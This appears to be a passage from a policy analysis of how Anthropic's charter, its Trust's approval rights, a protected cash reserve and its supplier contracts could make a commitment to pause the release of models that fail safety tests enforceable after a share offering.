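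Shareholders would also need a realistic way to enforce the rule. They can sue over a breach of the charter, but Anthropic made the separate agreement that governs its Trust much harder to enforce. Sharma reports that outside investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, alone or as a group, for a full year before they sue and throughout the case. At the offering price, that stake could cost up to $150 billion, or less if non-voting shares are excluded. Shares bought in the offering can't meet the one-year requirement until November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

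Trustee approval would work best as a condition for overriding a pause. A model that failed a test would stay unreleased unless the trustees approved its release, so a slow or divided Trust would leave the pause in place. Anthropic already requires the Trust's approval when it relies heavily on the argument about competitors' risks. It could extend that rule to every model that fails a test and move it from the scaling policy, which the board can change, into the charter. The trustees would need their own technical advisers, and the founders would need to give up some of their power to dissolve the Trust.

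A cash reserve would address a finance chief's objection that the company can't afford to pause. Twelve months of computing payments would come to $45 billion in the low case and $91 billion in the high case, or 18% to 37% of Anthropic's cash after the offering. The charter would have to restrict the reserve's use, because managers could otherwise spend it on more computing. Even with a protected reserve, someone would still have to order the pause.

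A developer could also negotiate with its suppliers for the right to defer payments or rent out its computers during a safety pause. Suppliers would charge extra for that right, so paying for it would be better evidence of the developer's intentions than any of the three clauses.
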